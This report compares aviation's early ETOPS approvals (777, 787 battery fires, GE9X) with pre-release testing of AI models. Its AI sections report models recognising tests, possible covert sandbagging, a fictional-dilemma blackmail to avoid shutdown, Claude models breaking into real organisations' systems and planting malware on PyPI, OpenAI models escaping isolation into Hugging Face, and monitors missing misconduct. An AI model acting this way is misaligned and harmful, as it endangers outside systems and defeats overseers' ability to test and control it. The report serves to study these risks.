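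Boeing had predicted one battery failure in 10 million flight hours, according to AVweb's *Battery Short Circuit Led To 787 Fire*, but two occurred within the first 100,000, which is 200 times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two failures so soon would have been about 1 in 20,000. With only two failures the true rate is uncertain, but even the lowest rate reasonably compatible with them is more than twenty times Boeing's prediction.

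The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents, found severe heat damage in four of the Boston battery's eight cells. It concluded that a short circuit inside one cell had caused it to overheat uncontrollably, and that the overheating had spread to the others. Flight International reported the NTSB's finding that Boeing had not guarded against the most severe effects of an internal short circuit, and that the FAA had failed to notice. Boeing's design was adequate only if the damage from a short circuit stayed within the cell where it began, and that assumption proved false.

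TIAX, a laboratory working for the NTSB, also tested forty cells from five other 787 batteries for signs of small internal short circuits and found them all normal. But when it took one cell apart, it found more than ninety creases running across the full width of the electrodes. TIAX and a second laboratory both found places where lithium might build up, which can lead to a short circuit. As with the 777's test engines, a component could pass its tests despite damage or defects that mattered later.

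Even with forty cells running continuously, a longer test would have taken more than two years, on average, to produce one failure at the observed rate. Each 787 has two of these batteries, with sixteen cells in total. A flight-test programme of 3,000 hours, about as long as the 777's, would have had a 6 per cent chance of including a failure.

The traditional waiting period would probably have exposed the 787's battery problem before ETOPS approval. A twin accumulates 250,000 engine-hours in 125,000 flight hours, and at the observed rate there is a 92 per cent chance of at least one battery failure in that time. The FAA's review would have covered such a failure, because the agency looked at serious failures of other systems as well as engine shutdowns. On the normal terms, the 787 would not yet have qualified for ETOPS when its batteries failed. The 787 gives critics of early ETOPS their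 best evidence of any aircraft approved early. The first fire started at the gate after a long ocean crossing, and nothing in the approval process had ensured that it would not start during the flight.

### Lessons from other people's batteries

Large lithium-ion batteries had almost no history in aviation, so the review of past problems had little to examine. The FAA acknowledged this in 2007, when it wrote special conditions for the 787's batteries. It relied instead on experience with mobile phones and electric vehicles, whose users had reported overcharging, over-discharging and flammable components. It also knew that lithium-ion batteries were more prone than older types to internal failures that could make them overheat uncontrollably.

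So the FAA knew about this type of hazard, but it and Boeing could not learn from phones how often cells of this size and design would short-circuit on an aircraft, or whether heat would spread from one cell to the next inside this particular battery. DeSantis reports an earlier warning about how violent a failure could be, when a prototype 787 battery exploded in a laboratory in 2006 and the building burned down. The pilots' union asked the FAA for stronger protection against fire, fumes and overheating, but the FAA left its conditions unchanged because it believed they already dealt with those concerns.

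All Nippon Airways had also replaced ten batteries in the months before the fire, five of them because the main battery's charge was unexpectedly low. Japan Airlines had replaced some too, and described this as regular maintenance. Ten replacements in such a small fleet were a reason to doubt a prediction of one failure in 10 million hours, although these faults may have been unrelated to the later failures.

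DeSantis argues that the reasoning behind ETOPS did not apply to the batteries at all. A new engine usually develops from a proven one, so its maker can expect it to be fairly mature when it enters service. He compares the lithium-ion battery to the first 767s, which were promising but had to be proven before the FAA let them cross oceans. In his view, such a battery should be proven mature before anyone uses it where a failure could threaten a flight. His argument is persuasive, and it avoids the circular problem that Boeing faced with the 777, because airlines can gain experience with a new battery in a less important role. Airbus was already using lithium-ion batteries on the A380 to a lesser extent.

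In 1994, a commenter warned the FAA that new technology has no previous failures to study. The FAA replied that tests would cover whatever experience did not. The commenter was right about the 787. Tests did not make up for the lack of experience with its battery, because Boeing and the FAA had misjudged which failure they most needed to design and test for.

Airlines began flying the 787 again in April 2013, although investigators did not yet know why the cells had failed. Boeing separated the cells better, narrowed the range over which the battery could charge and discharge, and enclosed it in a steel box with a vent to the outside. In ETOPS terms, Boeing could not be sure it had precluded another failure, so it relied mainly on protecting the aircraft from the effects. The aircraft's safety then depended much less on accurately predicting how often the battery would fail.

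### The 777-9 and its engine

The next test of early ETOPS is the 777-9, the newest and largest 777. Besides the 3,000 cycles for early ETOPS, its engine, General Electric's GE9X, has to pass a basic endurance test required of every new engine, at its limits of speed and temperature. The FAA explained in the Federal Register (2017) that the GE9X could not run this test without major modifications. General Electric had modified earlier engines for the test and then shown that the results still applied to the real design, but the changes to the GE9X would have affected the outcome.

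The FAA proposed an alternative test that could use a nearly unmodified GE9X. General Electric would use analysis to find the most punishing combinations of speed, temperature and thrust, then hold the engine at or beyond them long enough to show that no dangerous damage would develop in service. It would also have to prove that its analysis could accurately predict results for this engine. This is more sensible than testing an engine that will never enter service. But it depends partly on General Electric's own understanding of how its engine wears out, whereas a fixed test applies the same demands to every manufacturer.

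The engine has since developed cracks in an internal seal and in the thrust links, which transmit its push to the aircraft (Gracias, 2026, *The Largest Commercial Jet Engine On Earth*). Gracias puts the delay to the 777-9's launch at seven years. In September 2026 Rahul Ghai, GE Aerospace's chief financial officer, said he was confident that the seal would not delay the aircraft's planned entry into service in 2027, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X*. Both faults were found before the aircraft had carried a passenger, as Boeing had promised would happen with faults in the original 777. The delay also suggests that Boeing is not simply leaving known faults for airlines to deal with.

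According to Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing*, Boeing had not decided by June 2026 when to make the 777-9's ETOPS test flights, but its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said they would not delay deliveries. In November Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reported that certification as a whole was heading for another delay and that Boeing, the FAA and GE Aerospace were not commenting.

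Airlines could in principle take the 777-9 before it has ETOPS approval, as British Airways did with its first 777s. They would initially fly it within an hour of an airport, much as critics of early ETOPS had wanted for the original 777. Ten aircraft flying as much as United's first 777s did would log 15,000 engine-hours in about ten weeks. Boeing could then apply under the combined method, with a much smaller flight test.

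## How well tests before release have predicted the behaviour of AI systems

An airliner can stay in production for thirty years, so its service record remains useful long after the first delivery. AI models have much shorter lives. Between August 2025 and March 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, deployed four versions of its GPT-5 model, each with test results but no operating record of its own. Developers therefore depend heavily on the tests they run before release. In 2026 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic published studies that let readers compare such tests with how the companies' models later behaved.

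### What developers test

Developers report their tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They are the same model, but Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which introduces the next version, reports that the model scored 74.2 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when it could use tools. Like a successful diversion on one engine, a high score is good evidence that the model can do the task, but it is poor evidence of how the model will behave when it has a choice.

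In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or other AI models try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI tested its September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, with human red-teamers and difficult requests from real use, and found that it responded more safely than the previous model.

Behavioural audits test how a model behaves in a realistic situation. Anthropic uses one AI model as an automated auditor to put the new model into an invented scenario, such as a task it cannot finish without breaking a rule. Another model then grades the new model's actions. Developers also give some of this work to outside evaluators, such as Apollo Research, which tested Astra.

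Most of these tests use unusually difficult cases, just as engineers unbalanced the rotors in the 3,000-cycle engine test. The FAA had a formula for converting the extra vibration into ordinary wear, but AI developers have no established way to estimate from failures on hostile questions how often a system will fail in ordinary conversations.

### Forecasts checked after release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well tests forecast the behaviour of the company's own models. They took real ChatGPT conversations with one version of GPT-5, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the next version write the reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies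 to forecast how often the new version would misbehave after release. Once it was released, they ran the same checks on its real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations.

Replaying conversations was compared with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, both methods made a forecast and the real rate then changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the existing tests did so in seven. Coin tosses would get seven or more right half the time, but 12 or more only about once in 600 attempts.

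That is a poor result for the existing tests, although forecasting is only one of their purposes. Developers also use them to check how a model handles rare and dangerous requests, much as engine makers use bird-strike tests to check how an engine handles a rare danger rather than to predict its shutdown rate.

The replays also gave reasonable estimates of how often each misbehaviour would occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15. The 777's test flying could show only that its shutdown rate was probably no more than 25 times the standard. Much of the difference arises because replaying a conversation is far cheaper than flying an aircraft.

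The researchers also tried a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and it did almost as well. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. Replaying conversations beat the simpler forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, and was no better on the overall measure they had chosen in advance. Replaying did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The previous model's record was therefore a good guide to its successor, much as the FAA assumed for derivative engines. But it was least useful where behaviour had changed, and detecting such changes is the main reason to test a new model.

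The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's conversations using the same model and compared the results with real use. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. A test stand near sea level had a similar weakness, since it could run the same engine used in flight, but not under the same conditions.

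Reproducing those conditions is hardest for models that work as agents, because they change files and use other programs. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead used another AI model to imitate the other programs' responses. A checker then compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. At first the checker chose wrongly only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitating model also had the original code, past responses and some read-only access to real services, the checker chose wrongly 49.5 per cent of the time, almost as often as if it had guessed.

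OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays, but a service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce ten such failures daily on average.

Replaying conversations also depends on an operating record, since people must first have had those conversations with an earlier model. A new kind of product would have no such record, and people may use a more capable model differently. Outside evaluators usually cannot see the developer's records. Using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat still correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64 per cent of the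 time, which is useful but not much better than chance.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model, unlike a jet engine, may behave differently when it is being tested, because a test often looks different from ordinary use and the model can respond to the difference.

Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the same model and asked them whether each record came from real use or a test. They also searched the reasoning the model writes out before answering, called its chain of thought, for passages about how people might be checking or grading it.

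| Source of the record | Labelled as a test | Contained reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 29% |

The near-perfect labelling is less alarming than it looks, because the copies relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions, and a model that can recognise a test when asked will not necessarily behave differently during one. The reasoning about oversight is more worrying. Graders more often judged that it had affected the model's decisions in the alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, than in the replays. OpenAI states in a separate post that awareness of being tested has already influenced alignment test results.

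According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra recognised more often that it was being tested, and concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment in either direction. Developers can look for signs of this recognition in the chain of thought, but OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model. The company also admitted that it would probably be unable to catch Astra deliberately underperforming in secret.

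Each extra hour on the test stand makes the estimate of an engine's failure rate a little more precise. But if an AI model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more tests of that kind only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. Replaying real conversations addresses this problem better, because GPT-5.2 labelled the replayed conversations as tests no more often than it did real ones.

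### Training a model to pass

A test can also lose its value if the developer trains the model on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. The company had earlier found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, and it wanted to correct this in its Claude models.

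The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Its average rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with almost three times as much of this material.

Training on cases similar to those tests nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the tests, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits that used other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after training of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations far from its training examples, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

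A less direct method worked better, using conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations improved results on the original tests as much as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like cases. The resulting model also did best on the separate audit.

When Boeing redesigned the clamp that had depressurised two cabins, testing the new clamp gave good evidence of how it would perform in service, because similar forces would act on it in both settings. Training an AI model to pass a test, however, may improve its behaviour generally or may change only how it responds to scenarios like those in the test, and the original test cannot show which has happened. Kutasov and colleagues consider narrow training risky because it can hide misbehaviour without removing much of it. Developers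 need to keep some tests entirely separate from training, and even those are useful only if they cover the situations that matter.

### An exercise on the real internet

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. It found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and identified a fourth in August. In each exercise, the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional target's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

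The most serious case in Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies checking new software, but one system leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

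Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement at only 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic's first report had explained the incidents as mistakes about what was real. The company came to think that this explanation had relied too much on what the models wrote, and that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

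Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error when it found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise, and it downloaded user records and deleted an account. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran that part of the exercise, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

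Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Each run also involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found the real company, so a test of a few hundred actions would have shown only the permitted part of its behaviour. The 777's test flights were likewise too short to reveal slow oil leaks.

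Earlier system cards had described milder signs, such as Claude models acting recklessly to finish a task or finding excuses for breaking a rule. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions, only one of which had extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it could not finish a task properly. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version more useful, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers this choice a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. The decision resembles the engine makers' dismissal of "minor deviations" in their worn test engines.

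Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and made it a standard test. In 150 runs, it measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside system or planting malicious software.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

The three incidents first reported had involved only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the runs used different models and tasks, and the automated auditor in the new test tried to provoke misconduct. But the large difference suggests that the behaviour was rare mainly because the conditions for it were rare. The same was true of the fuel ice behind the crash of British Airways flight 38. An average failure rate is a poor guide to such a fault, because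 the risk can be tiny in most situations and very high in a few.

It is also hard to know how well the new test represents reality. The models took severely harmful actions only when they wrote in their reasoning that at least part of the situation was fake, and in this test they were right. Recognising a test might therefore make a model behave worse, whereas Apollo worried that it might make Astra behave better. When Anthropic edited the original record to tell Mythos 5 plainly that a host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by the original route, but less definite evidence barely changed its behaviour.

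Boeing could shut down one engine of an actual 777 over the ocean with only a test crew aboard, but a developer has no equally safe way to find out whether a model will attack a real company.

The incidents are also unrepresentative of ordinary use, because the models had instructions to hack something and were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards on the three main incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. A separate system that Anthropic uses to review records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it relied on the model's reasoning, which described the situation as a simulation. The system flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning and about 50 per cent when it could not.

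### Driverless cars and the miles they needed

Driverless cars are AI systems with a large operating record, and researchers estimated in advance how large it would have to be. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The same calculation, with hours in place of miles, gives 150,000 hours without a shutdown for a jet engine. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

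Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in this table are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
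|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. Waymo did the analysis itself, so some of the numbers depend on its choices. For example, it raised the injury-crash figure for human drivers because people do not report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have had about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

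An independent study found a smaller but still clear benefit. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Across four areas, the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, but in Austin their rate was higher. Waymo's own figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both results can be correct, because they cover different periods and kinds of crash, but they are a reason not to assume that the overall rate applies in every city.

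Waymo's record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock called for, but their figure assumed no deaths, and Waymo's summary counts deaths together with serious injuries. At the 2016 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in that distance, which is too few for a precise comparison.

Waymo uses tests and a formal safety argument to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release, and later uses these crash figures to check those methods. The figures are therefore good evidence that Waymo's tests before release have worked well on the streets where its cars drive, but those streets are a limited sample. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and Waymo says that none of its current cities gets appreciable snow.

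The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. Fortune reported that one car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

Crash rates from millions of miles on city streets could not have shown how Waymo's cars would respond to a closed freeway. Even a comparison that included freeways would not have counted this episode, because there was no crash. British Airways had a similar experience in 1997, when failing gearbox bearings kept its newest 777s off the Atlantic without affecting the engine shutdown rate. Waymo's freeway problem also involved several cars at once, as one would expect if they shared a software fault.

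## The arguments over accepting tests in place of a track record for AI

Waymo builds its track record on streets it has already mapped, but a company can release a general-purpose AI model to millions of people in a day. The main proposals for governing frontier models, the most capable ones, would not make developers wait for anything like 250,000 engine-hours of use. They differ on what developers should have to show instead, when, and to whom.

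### Tests and a written argument

Some researchers and companies would let a developer go ahead based on its tests if it also explained in writing why those tests show that the model is safe enough. Other safety-critical industries call such a document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

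A developer might claim, for example, that its model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, because the model failed certain laboratory-planning tests and its safeguards block such requests. Critics can challenge much more in this argument than in a bare list of scores, including whether the tests were hard enough and whether the safeguards work in every language.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developing a model as well as deploying it. It takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable. The FAA made a similar judgement when it decided that meeting all five of its requirements for the 777 was enough.

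OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It admits that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The company released GPT-6 Astra that month, so in practice it accepts tests and a less rigorous argument for now.

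The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Developers that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report by the time a model goes on the market, explaining why they consider its most serious risks acceptable. They must then monitor the model and report serious incidents, much as Boeing had to report problems after the 777's approval. But the AI Office does not have to approve the model before its release. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI.

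The code allows lighter checks for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. European aviation regulators likewise asked for fewer hours from derivative engines. OpenAI's replay study gives this approach some support, but a developer must first know that the new model is similar.

### Evidence from use

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform in the real world. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until after release. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it says governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early and may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for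 firm evidence.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, similarly concluded from its own work that capability testing before deployment was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had less time than it wanted with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, and thought that more effort would have drawn better performance from them.

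Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects to the timing of the tests. Outside evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, but some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the developer's own staff are using it. Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident at OpenAI, which the company describes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI's models were taking internal tests of their hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, when they got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have caught this.

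An engine on a test stand endangers almost nobody outside the site, so the FAA could treat the risk to the public as starting at approval. An AI model can put the public at risk earlier, while it is still being tested.

Evaluators have therefore begun to study how developers use their own models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one month. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The report describes what each company was doing with its models at the time, whether or not it was about to release one, while a system card describes a product.

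Using a model only inside the company that developed it is AI's closest equivalent to flying within an hour of an airport, because the company can watch the model closely and step in when something goes wrong. But the company's engineers are more like Boeing's test pilots than airline crews, because they know the system too well to make an ordinary user's mistakes. The Hugging Face incident also shows that harm does not always stay inside the company.

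### Risks that neither may cover

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of that incident, doubts that either tests or a track record is good enough evidence yet for judging the risk that humanity loses control of AI. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but training may just have taught the models to do well on them. A good track record is also of limited help, because AI might speed up its own development so sharply that the risk is hard to estimate even a few months ahead.

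Cotra thinks it is too early to talk about auditing safety cases, because companies' present claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. She wants developers and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can judge it. She expects the industry will eventually need shared technical standards that are enforced internationally.

Supporters of safety cases could reply that writing one forces a company to make its claims precise. The FAA made Boeing submit its failure analyses before the special ETOPS tests largely for this reason. This requirement worked because engineers already knew what an analysis of a generator or an oil pump should contain. Cotra argues that nobody yet knows what an analysis of loss of control should contain.

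A track record has another limit for the gravest risks. Regulators learned to prevent double engine failures by studying single ones, which left a crew alive to report what had happened. If smaller failures with the same causes also precede AI disasters, incidents like the one at Hugging Face are warnings, and a careful record of them could prevent something worse. But if the worst failure is of a new kind, or can happen only when a system becomes capable enough, the record will look good until that failure happens. The 777 had flown for more than twelve years without its record giving clear warning that ice in the fuel could stop both engines from responding, as it did on British Airways flight 38.

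None of these works appears to compare AI with early ETOPS, and OpenAI mentions aviation only as an example of rigour. The comparison below is therefore this report's own analysis. It covers how far AI meets each of the conditions that made the FAA's decision defensible.

### Known causes of past failures

Boeing could list what had gone wrong on earlier aircraft and, in most cases, say why. AI developers can also list past misbehaviour, and OpenAI's guidelines make investigating incidents part of a future safety case. But the causes are much harder to establish than those of a broken clamp, where engineers can measure the load and examine the metal. Anthropic, for example, revised its first explanation of the Claude break-ins within two months.

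Interpretability research, which examines the calculations inside a model, is the nearest equivalent of a teardown inspection. Goodfire, a company that specialises in it, will use these methods at OpenAI to monitor and debug training. The methods may reveal faults in a model, much as a teardown can reveal a worn bearing, but researchers will also have to decide which oddities matter, as engine makers do.

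If OpenAI is right that each level of capability brings new complexity, a frontier model may be more like the 787's batteries than the 777's engines. Boeing knew the general hazard of those batteries but still badly underestimated how often they would fail.

### A design that stays fixed

The FAA approved a particular combination of aircraft and engine and required further evidence for a significant change. Even this requirement did not always prevent problems, as British Airways found with the gearbox bearings on its heavier 777s.

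OpenAI deployed four versions of GPT-5 in about seven months. A developer can also change the instructions, safeguards and tools around a model without changing the model. Apollo points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. The FAA dealt with this by requiring each airline to get a separate operational approval, but most businesses that build products on an AI model need no comparable approval.

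AI could meet this condition better than aviation does. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, don't wear out, and a developer can keep them exactly as they were when tested. But developers change their models to improve them and to keep up with competitors. A rule that tied approval to one version and required new evidence for each important change would be technically feasible, but it would slow developers down.

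### Tests that resemble use

The 777's ground tests and its flights with United left out some of what airlines do, but an engine on a test stand burns fuel and turns generators as it would in service. OpenAI's replays of real conversations come fairly close to matching a chatbot's real use in this way. It is harder to imitate real use for an agent that works for hours and changes other systems as it goes.

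Tests that are difficult enough are also becoming harder to find. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon on largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks with checkable answers.

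Timing three people on each of 100 tasks of that length would take 8,100 hours, or about four years' work for one person. By the time a small team had finished, the tasks might be too easy for the best models.

Tasks that require judgement are harder still to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These weaknesses also make testing harder, because developers can't simply hand the design and marking of such tests to AI.

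The difficulty of measuring capability affects safety cases too, because they often rely on a model being unable to do something dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought the models had plausibly already crossed a threshold meant to give early warning, so it was unclear whether the warning had been triggered.

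### A failure that someone can count

An engine shutdown is hard to miss, and people usually agree on whether one has happened. The shutdown rate didn't count some serious problems on the 777, such as the oil-pump shaft that broke shortly before landing, but the FAA and Boeing could at least agree on the number.

Some AI failures are just as clear, such as a car crash or an intrusion into another company's computers. Deception of a user is much harder to identify, and developers often rely on another AI model, a grader, to find it. Suppose ten replies in every 100,000 are deceptive. A grader that catches 80 per cent of them, and wrongly flags one honest reply in 1,000, will flag about 108 replies, only eight of which are deceptive. Unless people checked every flagged reply, the developer would mostly be measuring the grader's mistakes.

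Some outside evaluators are therefore examining OpenAI's methods for detecting misbehaviour in its models. Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks reviewing how well the company's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo will assess whether OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning about undermining its controls. It is sensible to establish both before anyone relies on a low count of failures.

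### What is easier for AI

AI developers can run far more tests than Boeing, which had a few thousand engine-hours of testing, each of them expensive. If a million representative test conversations produced no failures, the calculation used for engines would put the failure rate below about three in a million, with 95 per cent confidence.

Copies of a model are also identical, so a test of one applies to every other copy that runs with the same settings and tools. A test of one 777 engine was an imperfect guide to the others because the engines varied in manufacture and assembly.

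AI models can also be repaired faster than engines. Pratt & Whitney was still replacing weak turbine vanes, one engine at a time, two years after the 777 entered service. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user within hours. The company loses this advantage if it has published the weights, because it cannot update other people's copies.

Speed also makes a track record quicker to gather, which weakens the case for doing without one. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and its developer wants to show that a certain failure occurs less than once in 10 million. About 30 million conversations without that failure would be enough. If the developer gave the new model only 1 per cent of the traffic, it would have them in a month. Boeing's customers faced a two-year wait for 180-minute approval, so Boeing had a much better reason to ask for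 an exception.

### What those advantages leave out

A 777 spends nearly all its time in a few phases of flight, within known limits of speed, weight and temperature. People can ask an AI model about anything, and an agent can meet new combinations of websites, files and instructions. Whether a million tests is a lot depends on the range of situations they have to represent. Of Anthropic's 141,006 hacking exercises, the ones that mattered were the very few in which a model reached real systems.

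Some users will also look for weaknesses. Suppose one in 100,000 ways of wording a forbidden request gets past a model's safeguards. The model will almost certainly refuse someone who asks once. An attacker whose program tries 10,000 wordings a day has about a 75 per cent chance of success within two weeks, and can then share the successful wording with others. Until then, the failure rate among ordinary users would barely have changed, so it would have given no warning. Engines do not have this problem, because bad weather does not adapt to get better at stopping them.

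Identical copies also share their faults. Suppose a developer uses one copy of a model to check another's work, and each misses a dangerous mistake one time in 100. If they erred independently, both would miss it one time in 10,000. If half of each copy's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss it about one time in 200, or fifty times as often. The ETOPS formula also understates the risk when both engines share a weakness. A faulty update can reach every user as quickly as a good one, which is a reason to introduce updates gradually.

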